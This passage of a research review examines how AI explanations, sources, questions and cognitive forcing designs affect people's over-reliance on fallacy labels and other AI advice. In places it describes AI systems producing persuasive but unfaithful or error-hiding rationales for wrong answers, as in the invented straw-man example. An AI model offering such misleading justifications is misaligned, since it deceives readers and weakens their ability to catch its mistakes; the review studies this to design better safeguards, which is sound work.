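| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. The differences between rows matter more than the figures themselves.

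Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made them follow right answers more often and wrong ones less often. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in following wrong answers.

The best version depends on how often the AI is right. If people responded at the same rates to a system that was right 80% of the time, explanations with sources would give the highest accuracy, at 69%, compared with 65% for sources alone. If the system was right only 35% of the time, as could happen with flags on a forum where fallacies are rare, sources alone would do best, at 46%, compared with 43% for explanations with sources.

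Without sources, participants could hardly tell good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification for right answers at 5.52 and for wrong answers at 5.51. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was wrong and had no sources, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask one if they saw no explanation, compared with 27.6% if they saw an explanation. This fits the cost-benefit rule, since a convincing explanation lowers what people expect to gain from checking.

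With sources, the ratings did differ between right answers with an explanation (5.99) and wrong ones (5.44). But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, 37.0% of those who opened a source answered correctly, compared with 24.2% of those who didn't. People who click may be more careful in general, so the links probably don't explain the whole difference. Kim and colleagues also found that nearly all of the sources were relevant and accurate. Links to pages that are wrong or don't exist could make an answer look better supported than it is.

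Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one for the question about Brazil, for example, gave the wrong answer "yes" but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, so Brazil has less than half. Participants followed the answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

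Kim and colleagues didn't create these contradictions, and the three questions may have been easier for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that an explanation can help readers even when the model is wrong, if it includes facts they can compare. Many readers will still miss the contradiction, since participants went along with about seven in ten wrong answers even in these cases.

### When the evidence is one click away

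In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that explanations don't have to increase over-reliance. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict, a certainty score and two documents that participants could open on the same page. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

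Everyone could open the documents, but the explanations differed by group. One group saw only a restatement such as "The AI system has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty." Another read the model's reasons for its verdict, with references to the documents. A third read about the passages that had made the model more or less certain.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination |
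|---|---|---|---|
| Restated verdict | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. People who read reasons for the verdict used wrong verdicts four percentage points more often than those who saw a restatement, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a four-point decrease to a 12-point increase. The experiment therefore rules out a large rise in over-reliance, but not a moderate one. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any, which probably made it easier to turn down a verdict than in ordinary reading.

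Participants read far more of the evidence than those in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Putting the documents on the same page removed most of the effort of checking. The time limit and the instruction to assess the AI's verdict may also have encouraged people to look.

Participants used the explanations partly in place of the documents. In the restatement group, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% in the groups that read fuller explanations. Reading less didn't measurably harm their decisions, perhaps because the explanations often contained the decisive passage. For example, the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build left out part of the statement behind it. The explanation quoted that statement, according to which a badly placed windmill may never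 generate that much energy but one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

One participant reported that reading the explanations sometimes revealed "errors in the AI's logic". The ratings support this. People who read reasons for the verdict rated them 5.47 out of 7 for usefulness when the verdict was right and 4.76 when it was wrong, a much clearer difference than Kim and colleagues found without sources. The reasons for the model's certainty worked less well, and some participants found them contradictory or confusing. One explanation listed a conflict that made the model more certain, then two matching phrases that made it less certain, and readers had to work out for themselves what this meant for the claim.

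People who trusted the system more also relied more on its explanations (a correlation of .26) and less on the documents (−.29). These correlations are weak, but they suggest that a rationale shown on its own may appeal most to the people who are least likely to check it.

### Explanations during annotation

The closest evidence for text labels comes from *Prompting in the Dark*, a study by He and colleagues. Twenty people, mostly graduate students, wrote instructions for GPT-4o to label the sentiment of tweets about COVID-19 on a five-point scale. They reviewed the model's labels, revised their instructions at least four times, and then labelled 50 tweets themselves. Eight saw the model's explanations and 12 did not, including two who had chosen not to use them.

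In the final task, people who had seen explanations agreed with each other more than the others did (average kappa .333 versus .193). He and colleagues conclude that the explanations drew people towards the model's view, but kappa here measures agreement among participants, not with the model.

Participants' own labels matched the labels GPT-4o produced from their first instructions for 59.0% of tweets in the group with explanations and 51.0% in the group without. He and colleagues attribute this difference to chance, because participants wrote those instructions before seeing any explanations. But participants labelled the 50 tweets at the end of the session, so the explanations could have shifted their judgments towards the model's. Chance is still a reasonable explanation, because the groups were very small and the rates were closer, at 56.3% and 53.5%, by the last version of the instructions.

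Participants who saw explanations also made fewer and smaller changes to their labelling rules. Two of these eight ended with rules that matched their judgments better than their first version, compared with seven of the 12 who saw no explanations. Perhaps having a plausible reason for each label made people less likely to question whether the rule behind it was the one they wanted. Yet participants liked having explanations, and one said they gave "some insights to modify my rules". Sentiment labels, like many fallacy labels, have no agreed right answer, so greater agreement with the model wouldn't prove over-reliance.

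### What a rationale needs to contain

Some of the conflict between these results comes from differences in what the explanations contained and what people could compare them with. The table shows four kinds of explanation content, with examples for the label "straw man".

| Content | Example | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Restated verdict | "This reply misrepresents the other side." | Nothing new |
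| Definition | "A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's position." | Whether the label means what they thought |
| Quoted words and the missing step | The reply's objection beside the proposal it answers | Whether the two match |
| Outside evidence | A link to the council's written proposal | Whether the posts describe the proposal correctly |

A restated verdict adds no information, but people may still value it. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only the verdict and certainty in sentence form rated this "explanation" 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one. Lai and Tan's randomly highlighted words had a similar effect on people judging hotel reviews. A restated verdict may therefore persuade readers as a rationale would, without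 giving them anything to check.

None of these experiments tested a definition on its own. A definition is easy to provide, and a developer can check it once for all labels of that type, whereas each generated explanation needs its own check. But the same definition appears whether the label is right or wrong, so readers have to apply it themselves. Definitions should help most when a model chose the label because of a single word. For example, a reader who learns that an ad hominem attacks a person instead of answering their argument may notice that a sentence labeled ad hominem for the word "charlatan" goes on to answer the argument in detail.

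Quoted words make this comparison easier. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants could see from the two population figures that the answer was wrong, and readers could have used the windmill quotation the same way if the verdict had been wrong. Quotations suit argument labels especially well because readers can usually find the original on the same page. GPT-3's bus tour was also specific, but participants couldn't verify it from the headline.

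The litmus tests that Blodgett and colleagues wrote for their annotators could serve as a template. For a slippery slope, the interface could quote the words that describe the starting event, the resulting event, and the link between them. If the model can't find a quotation for one of these elements, the reader can see which one is missing. A developer could also phrase the missing element as a question.

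Readers need outside evidence when the passage alone can't show whether the label is right, as with "cherry picking". Kim and colleagues' results suggest that links help, and Warren and colleagues' results suggest that people read the evidence far more when it is already on the page. For labels such as "appeal to emotion", though, outside evidence may distract from the question. Accident statistics can show whether a lower speed limit is a good idea, but not whether the resident's sentence about parents was a fair point.

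### Two rationales for one wrong label

Suppose a resident on the town forum writes, "Lower the limit to 20, and close School Lane to cars from 8 to 9." A neighbour replies, "If you close the lane, my mother's carer can't reach her in the morning." The browser extension labels the reply "straw man". The label is wrong because the resident did propose closing the lane.

One possible rationale hides the mistake:

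> The original post is about making the road safer for children by lowering the speed limit. The reply ignores this modest goal and attacks a much more drastic measure that is easier to reject.

Another rationale for the same label exposes it:

> The reply objects to closing the lane. The original post doesn't propose this. The original post reads in full: "Lower the limit to 20, and close School Lane to cars from 8 to 9."

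The first rationale reads better and sounds more like an expert. It describes the original post accurately but leaves out the second half. Readers would have to scroll up and reread the post to notice the omission, and the rationale gives them little reason to do that. The second contradicts itself within three sentences, much like the explanation about Brazil, so readers can check it in a few seconds.

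A model that overlooked the second half of the post probably wouldn't quote it, so the developer shouldn't leave the choice of quotation to the model. The software could copy in the whole post the neighbour was answering and check that every quotation in the rationale appears word for word on the page. If the original post isn't available, the space for it stays empty, so the reader can see that the tool had nothing to compare the reply with.

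The same format should make correct labels more convincing. If the resident had asked only for a lower limit, the quotation would show that the neighbour was objecting to something nobody had proposed. Readers would have better reason to follow correct labels and reject wrong ones, which would improve discrimination between the two. No experiment described here has tested this with fallacy labels.

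Quotation helps less when people disagree about the standard for applying a label. Quoting "Think of the parents who will get that phone call" shows that the sentence is emotional, which is already obvious, but not that the emotion takes the place of a reason. A better rationale would also quote the next sentence, where the resident may have given the accident figures, but some readers would still disagree about whether the first sentence was legitimate.

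Few participants in the *Iffy-Or-Not* study opened the explanations behind the highlights, so where the rationale appears matters too. If readers have to click to see the quotations, most may see only the words "straw man". Showing both quotations beside every label would take up more of the page, but two short quotations need less space than a paragraph of generated prose.

### Whether the reason is the real one

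Readers may also assume that a rationale describes how the software arrived at its label. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine took its explanations, at least in some cases, as describing how it had reached its answers. This can be mistaken. For the main experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, and it wrote explanations for both right and wrong answers.

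*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model made its decision. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a model might label a sentence "ad hominem" because it contains an insult, but explain the label by saying that the writer avoids the opponent's argument.

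To judge that one sentence, a reader needs a correct reason, even if it isn't the model's own. If the writer really does avoid the argument, the label is right however the model arrived at it. But an unfaithful rationale misleads the reader about later labels. A reader who wrongly believes that the tool compares insults with arguments will trust its next "ad hominem" label too much, and won't know to watch for sentences that contain both an insult and a good argument.

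## Questions, delays and judging before seeing the label

A reader can accept the label "straw man" without looking at the rationale beside it. Some designs are meant to prevent this by giving the reader something to do. On the town forum, the extension could show a question instead of naming a fallacy, prompt the reader for their own judgment first, hide the label behind a button, or delay it for a few seconds. It could also show the label immediately and let the reader dispute it.

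### One flaw as a label, an explanation and a question

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), one of the few experiments on reasoning itself, supports asking questions. In the experiment, 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid under three conditions: no feedback, an AI system's explanation of why the reasoning held or failed, and a question about the reasoning.

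One of the statements, which Microsoft reproduces, is that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity. The only support given is that Britain repealed its 2010 Equality Bill. The table presents the flaw as a question, a label and an explanation. The question is a shortened version of the one participants saw, and the label and explanation are invented for comparison.

| Form | What the reader sees | What the reader still has to do |
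|---|---|---|
| Label | "Hasty generalisation" | Find the generalisation |
| Explanation | "The conclusion covers all government action, but the evidence concerns a single bill." | Decide whether the explanation is right |
| Question | "If one British bill failed to bring about equality of opportunity, does it follow that no other government action could?" | Answer it |

To produce such a question, the system has to classify the statement and identify the step that decides whether it is valid. It then asks the reader about that step without giving the answer.

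MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that people who saw questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people who saw explanations or no feedback. It also reports that the questions made people want more information before making up their minds.

However, the AI system was always correct, so any hint in the wording of a question pointed to the correct answer. The experiment shows that questions can help people reason about a real flaw, but not that they help people resist a wrong label. The gain was on flawed statements, which people would also judge better if they had simply become more suspicious. Ruling this out would require evidence that they judged sound statements as accurately as before.

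Danry's thesis, *AI Enhanced Reasoning* (2023), treats deceptive explanations and AI-framed questions as separate topics. Combining them would provide the missing test, in which some questions are based on wrong classifications.

The example also contains a factual mistake that its question doesn't address. Britain didn't repeal the Equality Bill, which became the Equality Act 2010 and is still in force. A reader could answer the question correctly and still believe that the bill had failed. People tend to find information truer when they have come across it before. *“Questioning” the truth effect* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025) reports three experiments in which putting the information as a question reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

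### Questions that don't suggest the answer

The question "Does it follow that no other government action could?" plainly invites the answer "no". FallacyCheck, the browser extension by Kronhardt and colleagues, is designed to avoid such hints. It automatically scans a news article for fallacies such as appeal to emotion and ad hominem, and shows a non-leading question about each suspected one in a small box beside the text.

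In the only evaluation so far, a preliminary one, sixteen high-school students found the extension easy to use and said the questions helped them think critically. Most said they wouldn't have asked those questions without it. These impressions don't show whether the questions helped anyone find a real fallacy or recognize a sound passage.

The neighbour's reply about closing School Lane, which the extension wrongly labelled a straw man, shows why the wording matters. The extension could turn its suspicion into either of these questions:

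- "Does wanting a lower speed limit mean wanting to close the lane?"
- "Which part of the original post does this reply answer?"

A hurried reader will answer "no" to the leading question and conclude that the neighbour was unfair. To answer the non-leading one, the reader has to go back to the original post, where the proposal to close the lane is easy to see. If the resident had asked only for a lower limit, the reader would have found a real straw man by answering the same question, because its answer depends on the text and not on whether the model was right.

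### Whether a question still implies a verdict

If the extension shows a question only where the model has found a possible flaw, a reader who knows this can infer from even a neutrally worded question that something is probably wrong.

In the earlier forum example, 10% of sentences are fallacious. If the model also flags 20% of the sound ones, a flagged sentence has a 35% chance of containing a fallacy. Replacing every label with a question doesn't change these odds, so either one should raise a well-informed reader's suspicion from 10% to 35%. But the question doesn't name a fallacy, so the reader has to find a specific fault before accusing the writer of one.

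A developer could weaken the signal by also attaching questions to passages the model considers sound. The model flags 277 of every 1,000 sentences. If the extension added questions to another 277 random unflagged sentences, the share of questioned sentences with a fallacy would fall from 35% to about 18%. But readers would face twice as many questions, and most of the extra ones would be about sentences without a fallacy. The extension would also have to use the same kind of question for both groups, or readers would soon learn to tell them apart.

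Questions don't solve the problem of unmarked text either, since readers may think that a passage without one has passed inspection.

### Judging first, waiting, or asking for the label

Designers call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and having to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Forcing functions are meant to interrupt a quick, habitual judgment long enough for the person to think it through.

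The standard early test with AI advice is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 crowd workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, wrong on a quarter of the meals, suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw its advice at once, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others got it in one of three ways:

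1. They made a full decision alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
2. They waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image.
3. They saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove. The figures for right advice are estimates worked out from the published averages.

| | Advice at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
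|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | about 72% | about 67% | – |
| Wrong advice followed | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by 16 points and lowered agreement with right advice by only about five, so discrimination rose from roughly 8 points to 19. This is a much better trade-off than a uniform hedge that merely makes readers reluctant to agree. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, participants without AI still did far better than any group that saw its advice.

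The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one. But they would work quite differently on a forum.

In a judge-first design, the extension marks a sentence without naming a fallacy, and the reader chooses "sound", "flawed" or "not sure". The label then appears, and the reader can revise the choice. This order prevents the label from anchoring the first reading and shows the reader where their judgment conflicts with the label, which is where a second look is most useful. But the mark itself suggests that something is wrong, unless the extension also marks sentences in which it found no fallacy.

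Judging before seeing the label does not eliminate deference. In several of the experiments described earlier, participants made a first judgment and still followed much of the wrong advice.

Whether a delay helps depends on what the reader does while waiting. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form a hypothesis during the wait and then test the AI's explanation against it. Their participants couldn't move on to another meal, but a forum reader can scroll to the next post and miss the label. A 30-second delay for each of 20 labels would also add ten minutes to the time needed to read a page.

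Showing labels on request is the least intrusive of the three. It lets readers judge a post for themselves if they want to, and Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts what someone already thinks. But an opponent of the speed limit might request labels only for posts that support it, and so see criticism of only one side. Readers who don't think to request labels get no help with the fallacies they miss.

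### Newer tests and levels of automation

Later results for cognitive forcing are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But it also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Withholding information to slow acceptance can also make answers harder to check. In another experiment the paper cites, showing people part of an AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it further.

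Another way to make readers decide for themselves is to automate less of the task. Software can gather relevant material, assess it, or recommend a conclusion, and each further step leaves less for the reader to do. An extension that labels a reply "straw man" draws the conclusion for the reader, but it could instead just gather the material by showing the reply beside the post it answers.

Two recent studies suggest that AI help is safer when the model gathers material without giving its judgment. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims on which the model had fairly low confidence. Showing them the evidence and search results without the model's judgment raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. No other form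 of help raised accuracy where the model was right without lowering it where the model was wrong.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools for checking AI answers against a document. With explanations from a language model, people relied more on the answers and were worse at detecting errors than with the document alone. Showing the most relevant passages reduced reliance. To explain the difference, the researchers cite older findings that automation often improves performance when it helps people find information, but that when it helps them decide, they disengage and lose track of the details they would need to catch a mistake.

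Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues (2025), in *Keep talking and nobody decides*, found the opposite pattern for accuracy. Their 99 participants judged whether social media posts contained misinformation, with a chatbot beside each post. Each participant used two versions of the chatbot, for five posts each, that differed only in the opening message. In one, the chatbot said whether the post contained misinformation, using "may", "probably" or "definitely". In the other, it said that there were many opinions about the post. Both versions then asked how they could help.

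| Opening message | Posts judged correctly | Messages sent per post |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 82% | 1.14 |
| Open | 76% | 1.29 |

People engaged a little more with the open version but made more mistakes. Both differences were statistically significant, and trust in the two versions was about the same. Mortaga and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have made people less sure of themselves, or that people gave their own opinion too much weight after putting in more effort.

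The result depends on how accurate the recommendations were, which the researchers didn't vary. Suppose all of them were correct, and that a wrong one would have lowered accuracy to 40%. If accuracy with the open version stayed at 76%, the recommendations would lose their advantage once more than one in seven was wrong. Many fallacy detectors would probably exceed that error rate on a forum. But when a tool is very accurate, an open question deprives the reader of useful information, and more thinking may not make up for it.

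### Letting readers dispute a label

Readers can dispute a label only after it appears, so disputing can't prevent anchoring, but it can make clear that the label is open to question. In the simplest version, the reader chooses "accept" or "dismiss", and dismissing the label removes the highlight. The news extension by Fan and colleagues offers such a choice. A fuller version would let the reader give a reason, have the model reconsider the label in light of it, and show both the original label and the objection.

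*Iffy-Or-Not*, which Perrault (2025) developed with colleagues, also lets readers mark passages the model missed and explain their concern. Readers can then correct omissions as well as false alarms, and an unhighlighted passage looks less like one the model has approved.

*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) describes a system that teaches laypeople about fallacies through Socratic questioning. Language models play students who argue with the teacher, which gives an idea of what a real dispute would involve. One simulated student believes the disputed sentence is valid and can offer another reading of it, give counterexamples, ask the teacher for evidence, or change the subject. A "dismiss" button records none of this, so the developer can't tell whether a reader found a mistake in the label or just disliked it.

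However, people checking emissions tables rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter a correction, so an extension could let readers dismiss a label with one click and make giving a reason optional. None of the experiments described here compared labels that readers could dispute with labels they couldn't, so the effect on over-reliance is unknown.

A dispute feature inside the extension is also available only to people who have installed it. The resident whose post was labeled has the most reason to object but may never see the label.

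### Effort, dislike and who benefits

All of these designs take time. If each question takes ten seconds to answer, a page with 20 flags takes more than three extra minutes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much disruption can overload people, reduce their performance and lower their trust. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, questions from the AI encouraged engagement but made people trust the system less and consider it less reliable.

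Buçinca and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence that people dislike forcing designs than its reputation suggests. Participants found these designs significantly more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 when the advice appeared at once), but they were nearly as willing to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), and that difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment showed more clearly that people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A developer who chooses the design with the best ratings may therefore choose the one that encourages the most over-reliance.

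Need for cognition, the degree to which a person enjoys effortful thinking, may decide who benefits. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants on this trait and looked at the meals where the AI was wrong:

| Correct when the AI was wrong | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, high need for cognition | 8% | 29% |
| Ingredient to remove, low need for cognition | 9% | 26% |
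| Whole replacement, high need for cognition | 2% | 11% |
| Whole replacement, low need for cognition | 3% | 6% |

People high and low in need for cognition both improved at finding the ingredient to remove, but only those high in it improved significantly at the much harder task of choosing the whole replacement. In the psychiatric experiment, too, the forcing designs failed especially among people low in need for cognition. Anyone who pauses to look may be able to tell that a "no evidence given" label is wrong, while pausing may help only people who enjoy thinking to judge a disputed appeal to emotion. *Iffy-Or-Not* participants who got less enjoyment from thinking used its features more, but this doesn't show that they benefited from them.

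A developer could limit readers' effort by interrupting them only when the model's confidence is low. In the earlier example of a varying hedge, 24 of 100 labels carried a hedge, including 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Asking a question only on those 24 would avoid about three quarters of the interruptions and still cover more than half of the mistakes.

People who find the tool tiresome can also remove it, and may then lose its benefits. *Think Fast, Think Slow, Think Critical* (Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues, 2024) reported that ClarifAI, a propaganda detector with explanations, encouraged more critical reading of news. *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (Hoferer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 506 people, tested a browser extension that highlights 14 propaganda techniques in text the reader selects. Different groups saw the highlights with explanations, with background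 information, or with both. People using the tool scored higher on a critical-thinking questionnaire than a control group without it. Their scores fell as soon as they read another article unaided, and hadn't recovered a week later.

Participants read different articles with and without the tool, always in the same order, so the change of article or tiredness may explain some of the drop. They also felt more aware of propaganda with the tool, but did not become significantly better at identifying propagandistic statements. A reader who feels more critical after answering an extension's questions may likewise be no better at judging the arguments.

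Someone who uninstalls a fallacy detector stops following its wrong labels but also loses its help. That loss is greatest for people who needed the help but found the questions too much trouble, since the users who remain are probably those who like examining arguments anyway. None of these experiments tested who would keep using a question-based tool over several weeks.
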